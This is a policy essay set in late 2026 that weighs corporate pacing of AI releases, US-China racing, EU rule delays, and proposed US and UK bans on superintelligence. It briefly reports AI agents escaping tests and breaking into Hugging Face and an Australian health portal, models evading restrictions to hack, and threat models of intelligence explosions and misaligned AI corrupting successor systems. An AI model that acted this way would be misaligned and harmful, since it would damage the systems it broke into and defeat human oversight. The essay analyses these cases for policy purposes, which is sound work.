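Google released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks up to November 18, although Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September. OpenAI warned in August that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and had released it by early September. By late November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2.

These releases don't show that the pacing was fake, because before announcing any delay, companies had already trained much of what they sold in the autumn, and the effects of Anthropic's pretraining delay should not appear until 2027. But a company that expected its rivals to hold back could have held back its own products without falling behind, and none of the leading companies held back for long while the others released products. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to Nolan to be competing to look the most careful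 without slowing so much that they lost customers.

The stock market added to the pressure, since investors who have paid for fast growth are likely to expect it. In September, both companies were reportedly preparing to list at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the pretraining delay. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was talking of a potential $30 trillion market while its chief executive called for slower progress.

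### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. Karpf is far more sympathetic to regulation but also distrusts Amodei. He argues that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, so a slowdown organised on its terms might protect its lead even if Amodei's worry is genuine. Other critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, or a way to get legal protection or a higher share price.

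The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the standards body than against the laws Amodei has proposed. Three of the largest developers would write the standards without government supervision, and smaller companies might have to meet them to win customers. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company seeking one convenient set of rules would normally want federal law to override state law.

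Compliance costs don't always favour large companies either. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That cost grows with the scale of a company's work, so it affects large developers too. The cost of accommodating evaluators is closer to fixed, so it would be a greater burden for a small company.

Amodei had also proposed legislation before the summer's incidents, in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so he didn't invent his policy to exploit the alarm. He may still have used the alarm, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do, to promote a policy that suits his company.

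Klonick complained that OpenAI's account of the escape advertised its model. That complaint is harder to make against Anthropic, whose report described its own misconfigured tests and a model that got in through weak passwords. Anthropic's account then became less flattering. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its later assessment, it admitted that audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst whom Osmonbekov quotes, thought the incidents had damaged trust in frontier models and that their makers would lose business.

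There is little evidence that Amodei is seeking protection from liability. In his November essay, he wrote that AI companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey an AI law. The antitrust waiver he requested would give legal protection, but from a different kind of claim. His position does not show what OpenAI, Google or Meta would accept.

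The timing only partly fits the share-price theory. Alberto reports that some people read the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's listing, and it appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares. The pretraining delay became public after trading had begun, too late to raise the price that the first investors paid. It could still raise the price afterwards if investors see the company as careful, or lower it if they worry that the product will be late.

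The companies have made some sacrifices that a purely cynical strategy would avoid. OpenAI gave up a planned release and delayed its largest training run. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of pretraining, and Amodei says it has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead. These sacrifices make it harder to dismiss the warnings as talk, but a delay of a few weeks may also be worthwhile as marketing for a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals.

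A sincere company can also profit from its warnings. Someone who believes Anthropic is safer than its rivals will think that helping Anthropic helps the world. In the race models, that belief can be dangerous when several companies hold it about themselves. The motive matters less if a government can enforce the result. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not make that decision. Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

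### How outsiders could check

Outsiders know about the pretraining delay mainly because Amodei announced it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a deception. This is plausible because employees of AI companies have spoken out before, but few of them may know the whole training schedule.

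The most direct evidence of whether Anthropic's delay was real would be its schedule from before the decision and records of how it used its computers afterwards. If the company had planned to start pretraining in November and then used the time for security work, the delay was real. If it moved the same computers to other work on capabilities, it lost much less than six weeks of progress. Evaluators working inside the company could check this and publish a yes-or-no answer without revealing how it trains its models. Anthropic's listing also helps a little, because a company that misleads investors about its plans can face legal claims.

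Motives are harder to check, but the theories predict different behaviour. A company that wants publicity would announce its delays loudly, keep them short and time them to coincide with share sales or hearings in Congress. One that wants to protect its lead would support limits while it is ahead and lose interest when it falls behind. One that wants regulatory capture would have its lobbyists ask for exemptions or federal rules that override stricter state laws, whatever its chief executive writes. A company that is mainly worried about safety would accept rules that hurt it more than its rivals and keep a delay in place after the public stops paying attention.

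The companies' record of keeping promises is not entirely reassuring. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in early 2026, and critics said it had broken commitments that people relied on. Its pretraining delay will be a better test in January. Amodei has said the company will postpone pretraining further if necessary. If the security work is unfinished by then and a rival has just released a better model, waiting would put Anthropic at a far greater disadvantage than it did in November.

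## Should governments answer alarm by speeding AI development up?

Alarm about AI becomes an argument for building it faster when people fear the technology less than they fear a rival getting it first. Sputnik had a similar effect in 1957. The closest parallel in AI is the American reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) puts R1's training cost at $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, though DeepSeek probably spent far more on development overall. DeepSeek also used chips that fell under American export restrictions.

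R1 had not malfunctioned or hurt anyone. On January 27 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that it showed how competitive the AI race would be, and that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks thought the order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would accept similar limits, and he thought it obvious that China wouldn't. But Trump had cancelled the order on taking office, before the DeepSeek scare. As with the Patriot Act, the event became a justification for a remedy that predated it.

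### Trump, Huang and the fear of losing

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, reporters in Ireland asked Trump about the idea. According to NDTV Profit, he answered that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". He said guardrails were possible. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen.

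The next day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone, Trump called the fears a hoax and said they helped political opponents and perhaps China. According to *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026), he also said the government had to act prudently without stopping an industry, and he wrote online that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

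Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax matters to his claim about winning, because the winner of the race gains only if it can control what it has built. His own administration has sometimes treated the danger as real. In June it used export-control law to take two Anthropic models off the market for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

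September's alarm didn't push American policy much further toward speeding up AI development, because the policy already had that aim. In July 2025 the administration had published a plan to accelerate innovation and reduce federal scrutiny. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports that in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and argued that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the United States in the global race.

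Huang was more careful than Trump. He praised Coxon's courage and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. But he thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He said that predictions of disaster aren't grounded in science, and that a company worried about its own models can slow down voluntarily.

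Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, so Huang has a lot to lose from a slowdown. Its shares fell 3.4% that day as investors worried about one. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but if speed and safety really are compatible, safety rules needn't slow development much, and there is less reason to avoid them. The companies also say they don't slow down because their rivals would carry on, and his advice to slow down voluntarily doesn't address this.

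### Europe's postponement

The European Union also loosened its AI rules in 2026, partly for fear of falling behind, but it had decided to do so before the summer's alarm. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, after a report by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi on Europe's weak competitiveness. The European Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. When the Council of the European Union approved the law on June 29, a minister from Cyprus, which held the presidency, called it a step towards a more competitive Europe.

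The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, six days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in. It postpones the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, from August 2026 to December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices and toys have until August 2028. The law did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so it did little to loosen the rules on the kind of model that caused the summer's incidents. It also bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without consent, a response to the Grok scandal.

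Competitiveness was not the only reason for the delay. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the technical standards weren't ready and denied that the EU was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. It is reasonable to postpone a rule until companies have the standards they need to comply with it.

But the delay may encourage companies to race to release products before the rules apply. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. In Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, says that hiring software, for example, could escape the rules indefinitely if it goes on sale before December 2027. Companies with the riskiest products have the most to gain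 from launching early. People who think the act demands too much were also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic because they delay the act's excessive requirements without removing them.

The alarm seems to have pushed Europe towards regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen answered American objections in the autumn by arguing that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and again pressing for global rules, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

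### Does a lead over China protect security?

American politicians rely most on the security argument. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that authoritarian governments had used stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The security argument has some scholarly support. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued decades ago that a much stronger side can get its way without fighting, and that the weaker side would be foolish to attack. If AI gives a country that much superiority, it matters a great deal which country has it.

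Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts that the rivalry is real but objects to giving up oversight for the sake of a lead. He argues that this bargain makes sense only if three things are true:

- a burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly close
- oversight slows developers enough to matter
- being first adds more to security than weakly governed AI takes away

Abiri rejects all three. His evidence against a durable lead comes mainly from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and private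 investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Methods spread through published research, downloadable models and researchers who changed jobs.

These figures probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. Leading models were nearing the maximum score on MMLU by 2024, which left little room for a difference between the two countries' models. The figures are also almost two years old, so they can't be used to measure the lead in December 2026. They do show that a country with far more money and chips failed to keep a large lead in test scores for even a year.

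The best reply to Abiri is that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, because a country with more computers could run more artificial researchers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has argued that early leadership brings compounding advantages. Nobody has yet been able to test this for automated research. If the argument is right, a lead is more valuable, but caution is too, because the advantage would come from recursive self-improvement, which people may not be able to control.

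Abiri's evidence on how much oversight slows AI developers is more mixed. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorisation 40% faster than usual, though firms that join such a scheme may be better prepared than others. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. They held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months, but most leading models later got through the process within weeks. Chinese developers nearly closed the gap in test scores while these rules were in force. But the rules deal heavily with what a chatbot may say, so we can't infer from them how much thorough safety testing would slow developers.

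OpenAI's 20% estimate for the computing cost of monitoring gives a better idea. Suppose an American developer has a six-month lead, monitors everything it does, and makes progress in proportion to the computing power it has left. It would advance at 1/1.2 of its former speed, or about 83%. If a Chinese rival kept moving at the developer's former speed, it would catch up after:

6 months ÷ (1 − 1/1.2) = 36 months

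The six-month lead is invented, and a rival that was already gaining would catch up sooner. But the calculation suggests that a country with even a short lead can add a lot of oversight without falling behind. A long halt by that country alone would use up the same lead in six months.

The summer of 2026 provides some evidence that being first in AI doesn't necessarily make a country safer. Agents from an American company broke into Hugging Face, which is also American, and the health portal of an allied government, Australia. A fast developer can also lose its lead overnight if a rival steals its model's weights. Anthropic said it delayed pretraining partly to protect its weights, so the delay may have helped preserve an American advantage.

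Abiri goes further and argues that racing without rules makes countries less secure in the near, medium and long term. That seems too sweeping. A government benefits if its AI finds holes in its networks a few months before an enemy can exploit them, even if the enemy soon has a similar model. The benefit is much more doubtful for a system that its owner can't reliably control.

Giving up oversight is justified only if all three premises hold, and the evidence for each is weak or mixed. The case for wanting a lead is stronger than the case for deregulation. A government can pay for computers, protect its companies' models from theft and still require those companies to test what they build.

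### Do defenders need the best models?

Sam Altman made the defensive argument in December 2024, when he said that the United States had to lead in AI because its adversaries were going to use the technology. Criminals will use new models whether or not they are allowed to, so a hospital or power company with an old model may face attackers with a new one. The Hugging Face incident supports part of this argument. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the company used a Chinese model to help defend itself, which suggests that defenders will use any capable model they can get.

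However, defenders benefit most from getting a model before attackers do, and a general release gives it to both at once. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview fits the defensive argument better than a race to release does, though the reported leak suggests such a head start may be short. Defenders also need time to install fixes after a model finds flaws, and faster AI development leaves them less time to do so.

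Altman no longer treats the rivalry as a sufficient reason for speed. In September 2026 he said that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Amodei has moved in a similar direction since 2023, when he told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries who don't share American values. Both still want the United States to lead, so they have mainly changed their minds about how much speed that requires.

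### What would delay cost?

A slowdown could also cause deaths by delaying cures. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that the same AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could help others develop a vaccine against it, perhaps even a universal one. It argues that hampering AI might deprive humanity of the tools it needs against pandemics, asteroids and runaway climate change. Trump made the economic case when he told Huang's audience that data centres make states wealthy and would be "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

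These benefits could be very large, and people who want a slowdown should count their loss as a real cost. A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that more advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year, and that a slowdown postpones this by one year. There are about 8 billion people alive. If we count only them, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the probability of human extinction by more than:

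5 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.06%

For someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, the delay would need to remove less than a hundredth of the risk to be justified. But the delay would have only drawbacks if the risk is practically zero, or if waiting doesn't reduce it, for example because careful companies wait while careless ones catch up. Advocates of delay would therefore help their case most by showing how the extra year would make AI safer.

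Medical progress also depends on much more than how quickly companies train new models, because researchers still have to test drugs on patients and regulators have to approve them. Better-run regulation can bring treatments forward too. Through a series of reforms that began in 1992, the United States cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 and approved more drugs than before. The Persuasion essay scorns talk of extinction and opposes a ban on superintelligence, but it also proposes that independent experts monitor, test and approve the more powerful AI systems, so it gives little support for leaving AI companies alone.

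### Are rules written in a panic bad rules?

Huang and the Persuasion essay both warn that panic makes people think badly about policy, and there is good evidence that it can. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the financial crisis, and Abiri cites an estimate that the act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In a survey of small banks, 90% reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgage. Love Canal and Germany's nuclear phase-out raise similar doubts about decisions governments make while people are frightened.

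This argument supports careful rules, though, and doesn't show that having no rules is better. A government worried about acting in haste could pass measures that expire unless legislators renew them, or start with duties it would want under almost any view of the risk, such as reporting serious incidents. Waiting for calm is also risky, because the policy window may close.

Fear of a rival can also lead to hasty decisions. Sacks drew a lesson about American regulation from a single Chinese model, made by DeepSeek, within days of its release. The model had caught up with American ones while China's own binding rules were in force, which hardly shows that regulation prevents progress. People who distrust decisions made in fear should be as wary of deregulating after a release like DeepSeek's as they are of regulating after an event like the Hugging Face incident.

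### Would China slow down?

Much of the case for speed depends on the belief that China would use an American slowdown to get ahead. Chinese officials and state media took the summer's events seriously, but hardly any of them proposed slowing down.

Three days after OpenAI's admission in July, the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, ran a commentary titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026). It blamed the incident on an American approach that leaves AI to the market and neglects safety. It also complained that Europe's strict rules hold back innovation, and said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. China's preferred position lies between the American and European approaches, with rapid development within limits set by the state.

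American calls for a slowdown met with suspicion in both China and the United States. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, presented the September proposals by Amodei, Altman and Musk as part of a "silent AI Cold War" to contain China. It quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who thinks American companies want to use safety to keep competitors out. The article doesn't explain why companies that want to contain China would offer to slow themselves down. But it correctly says that Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports, and a Chinese official could reasonably doubt a proposal for mutual restraint from a company that also wants to restrict China's access to chips. In the United States, Trump suggested that China might be behind the same calls.

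The strongest Chinese warning came on November 16 in *Qiushi*. 青 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

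The essay attacks export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and it spends more space on the gap between rich and poor countries than on extinction. It does not call for slower development. A follow-up on November 27, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), asks governments to set red lines for safety while leaving industry room to experiment. It suggests that countries first build trust by working on easier subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it would delay cooperation on the most dangerous systems.

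China is likely to add domestic rules whatever it decides about the pace of AI development. In September its authorities published a third version of their AI safety framework, which covers loss of control. On November 3 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. These steps contradict the common American claim that China leaves its developers unregulated. They don't show that China would give up any AI capability, and some Chinese companies are pursuing the same capabilities that frighten people in California. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports.

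Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation that promotes international talks on AI safety, thinks neither the US nor China will slow down alone. He told the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), that the two should first agree on what nobody should do with AI and set up joint ways to detect and respond to incidents. He sees some leverage in their dependence on each other, since American chips are important in China and Chinese models are popular around the world.

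If he is right, advocates of speed are correct that China wouldn't follow a unilateral American slowdown, but that doesn't mean it would reject a mutual one. Until November, neither government had made much effort to find out. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19 and said the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, two months after he had called the danger a hoax. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so it isn't clear whether the guardrails would slow down any developer in either country.

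## Should governments answer alarm with a pause or a ban?

A *pause* is a temporary halt to training or releasing AI systems above some level, and a *ban* is a lasting legal prohibition on a class of AI system. Campaigners were asking for a halt to the most advanced AI work long before the summer of 2026, but their demands have changed. In 2023 they wanted companies to pause for six months. By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had introduced bills that would make developing superintelligence a crime.

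### From an open letter to a criminal offence

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a later bill, reprints the letter's main request, that every AI lab stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the developers couldn't agree on it quickly.

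No leading developer paused after the open letter called for it, and no government ordered one to. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The letter carried no penalty for ignoring it, and because it called for everyone to stop together, each company could wait for the others to stop first.

The institute's much shorter statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The pioneering AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, signed it too. Unlike the 2023 letter, which set a time limit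 and a threshold that companies were about to cross, the 2025 statement set conditions for a kind of system that nobody had built, so a company could agree with it and carry on with its current work.

Bernie Sanders took a different approach in March 2026 with a bill, *S. 4214* (2026), that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. On September 3, after the Hugging Face incident but before Coxon's resignation, he and Greg Casar announced a bill aimed at superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a similar bill on September 8, the day Coxon made his warning public.

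### What the two bills would forbid

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced on September 23 covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

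The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

Much of the bill's reach comes from its list of six "precursor" traits, described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and even purely internal use by a company would count as deployment. The traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

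ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, wrote the British bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat, displace or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Developing one would be a crime if the developer intended to do so or was reckless about the risk.

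The draft also names four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. If a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of creating superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have. Intentionally automating AI research would be a separate offence with the same maximum penalties.

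| | US bill (Sanders and Casar) | UK bill (Sobel) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities |
| What else it restricts | Advanced AI development until federal rules exist, and any system with a precursor trait | Automated AI research, and work that improves precursor skills |
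| Maximum penalty | 20 years in prison, or forced dissolution of a company | Life in prison, or a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| International clause | US policy to seek agreements, work with allies and use export controls | A duty on ministers to seek a treaty with inspection and enforcement |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Introduced, without government support |

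Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American one will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bill. He told the United Nations on September 22 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he probably didn't know the word has a specific meaning. He had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

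Private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The British government won't back Sobel's bill but is looking at narrower measures against threats to national security, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

### The argument for a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that the harm from a superintelligence could be irreversible. People can close a reactor after an accident or withdraw a bad drug, but they might never regain control of a superintelligence that escaped and resisted correction. Supporters also argue that nobody can yet verify that such a system would stay under control, and that competition prevents any one company from stopping development until somebody can. They conclude that only a law binding every company can make them all stop.

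The evidence is strongest on control. Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that using AI systems to oversee other AI systems is an unsolved problem. As people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and expertise to notice faults, and a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it helps to build. Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, so this concern isn't confined to critics of the industry.

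Chan and colleagues also consider how fast the danger could arrive. In an *intelligence explosion*, AI would repeatedly improve itself, fast enough to fit years of progress into months. By Anthropic's own count, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

Whether AI progress speeds up once AI does all the research depends partly on a quantity called r, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. One study that the paper cites estimates that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

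Other obstacles might well slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Experiments may need ever more computing power, and a large training run can take three months. The estimates of r also rest on limited data. Still, laws take much longer than five weeks to pass, so a government that waits to see an intelligence explosion before legislating will probably be too late.

The claim about competition is mostly right but easy to overstate. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and concludes that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. But OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training that summer, though only for weeks.

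The last step does not fully follow, because if competition prevents restraint, a national law solves the problem only within one country. The argument therefore supports an international agreement more directly than it supports either bill, which is presumably why both bills have an international clause.

### Is slowing down enough?

Miotti thinks the chief executives who called for pacing in September proposed the wrong remedy. He writes that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because companies that work more slowly on a system nobody can control will still build it. He wants to ban only superintelligence and let other AI for defence, science and business continue.

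Miotti is right that pacing needs a stopping rule. If companies agree only on a speed, they will eventually reach superintelligence whether or not anyone has learned to control it. But a delay would still help if Dario Amodei is even partly right, since he expects an extra year or two of research to reduce the risk greatly. Miotti could reply that nobody can show in advance how much a year of research will improve safety.

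A ban also has to hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 6% with pacing, 1% with a ban that every country keeps, and 15% with a ban that fails, because the most reckless developers then build superintelligence in secret. If h is the chance that the ban holds, it is the safer choice when:

1 × h + 15 × (1 − h) < 6, so h > 64%

Someone who thinks pacing barely helps would accept a much lower chance. If the risk under pacing is 10%, h only has to exceed 36%. So people who agree about the danger of superintelligence can still disagree about a ban because they expect different things from governments.

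### Would it outlaw today's models?

Reason's main objection to the American bill is that its sponsors have already described current models as having the forbidden traits. When they introduced the bill, they said AI models had been shown to get around restrictions to hack into computers and to automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list of precursors. Since the bill covers possession, a business that runs its own copy of such a model might be breaking the law along with the company that trained it.

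The sponsors may not see this as a fault. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI, so it is meant to affect work that companies are doing now. But a bill can stop new training without making existing models illegal to own, and legislators who want only to stop new training should say so in the text. Casar cites a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence, but many of them may not want a ban that takes away a model they use at work.

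Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no agreed technical, scientific or legal definition. Definitions do differ. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. That is a much higher bar than outperforming humans in most domains, particularly if "human" means a typical person rather than the best expert in each field.

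The British definition doesn't compare AI with human minds, so a model that only proves theorems would be legal however good it was at that. The definition is hard to apply, though, because nobody can safely test directly whether a system could defeat an army. It may also be too broad, because a hacking agent that reliably evaded the police could arguably qualify if it did enough damage, though few people would call it superintelligent.

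Legislators often handle a vague danger by letting a regulator set measurable thresholds and revise them. ControlAI's draft bill partly does this. Ministers would prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering hacking material out of training data. Every six months, ministers would have to review their reasons for thinking the precautions were adequate and no stricter than necessary. This makes the law easier to correct, but companies could not know from the bill itself what they would have to do.

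### Rivals abroad and work in secret

Raus doubts that China would obey a ban, and argues that American companies would stop improving the models that defend the country while companies like DeepSeek kept going. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* calls this unilateral disarmament and adds that a government can't outlaw computational reasoning any more than it can outlaw mathematics.

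Casar answered the point about China in an interview, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). He thinks American rules would show that the United States is serious about a treaty. He also argues that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so stopping American progress and tightening export controls would slow China down. This could be partly true, since a developer that copies the leader has to make its own advances once the leader stops. But the copying developer would catch up first, and the effect of a unilateral halt would then depend on the remaining gap in chips and skill.

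Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it, using deterrence and the West's control of the chips that frontier training needs. This is more realistic about enforcement than a plan that relies on goodwill, but rival governments would have to believe that the coalition isn't secretly building superintelligence itself, and threatening them could make that harder to believe.

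Sanders and Casar both point to the Cold War. In Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), Sanders recalls that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached a nuclear arms agreement despite their differences. Their 1987 treaty shows that hostile governments can give up weapons they already have. Its inspectors could count missiles, but forbidden AI is harder to inspect for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and anyone can copy a finished model.

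Large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, which makes them easier to find than most computer programs. Under ControlAI's draft, designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and why. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and test its models without letting the company watch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, would go further and make developers post information about their training runs in a public database, according to Common Dreams. Violations would be hard to hide, but companies would also learn how close their rivals were, which can make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

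Inspection based on computing power also gets less reliable with time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. A fixed limit would let through increasingly capable systems, and a limit that fell each year would gradually reach smaller companies and universities. Verifying a pause of a few years looks feasible, because the largest runs would still need huge data centres, but verifying a permanent ban looks much more doubtful.

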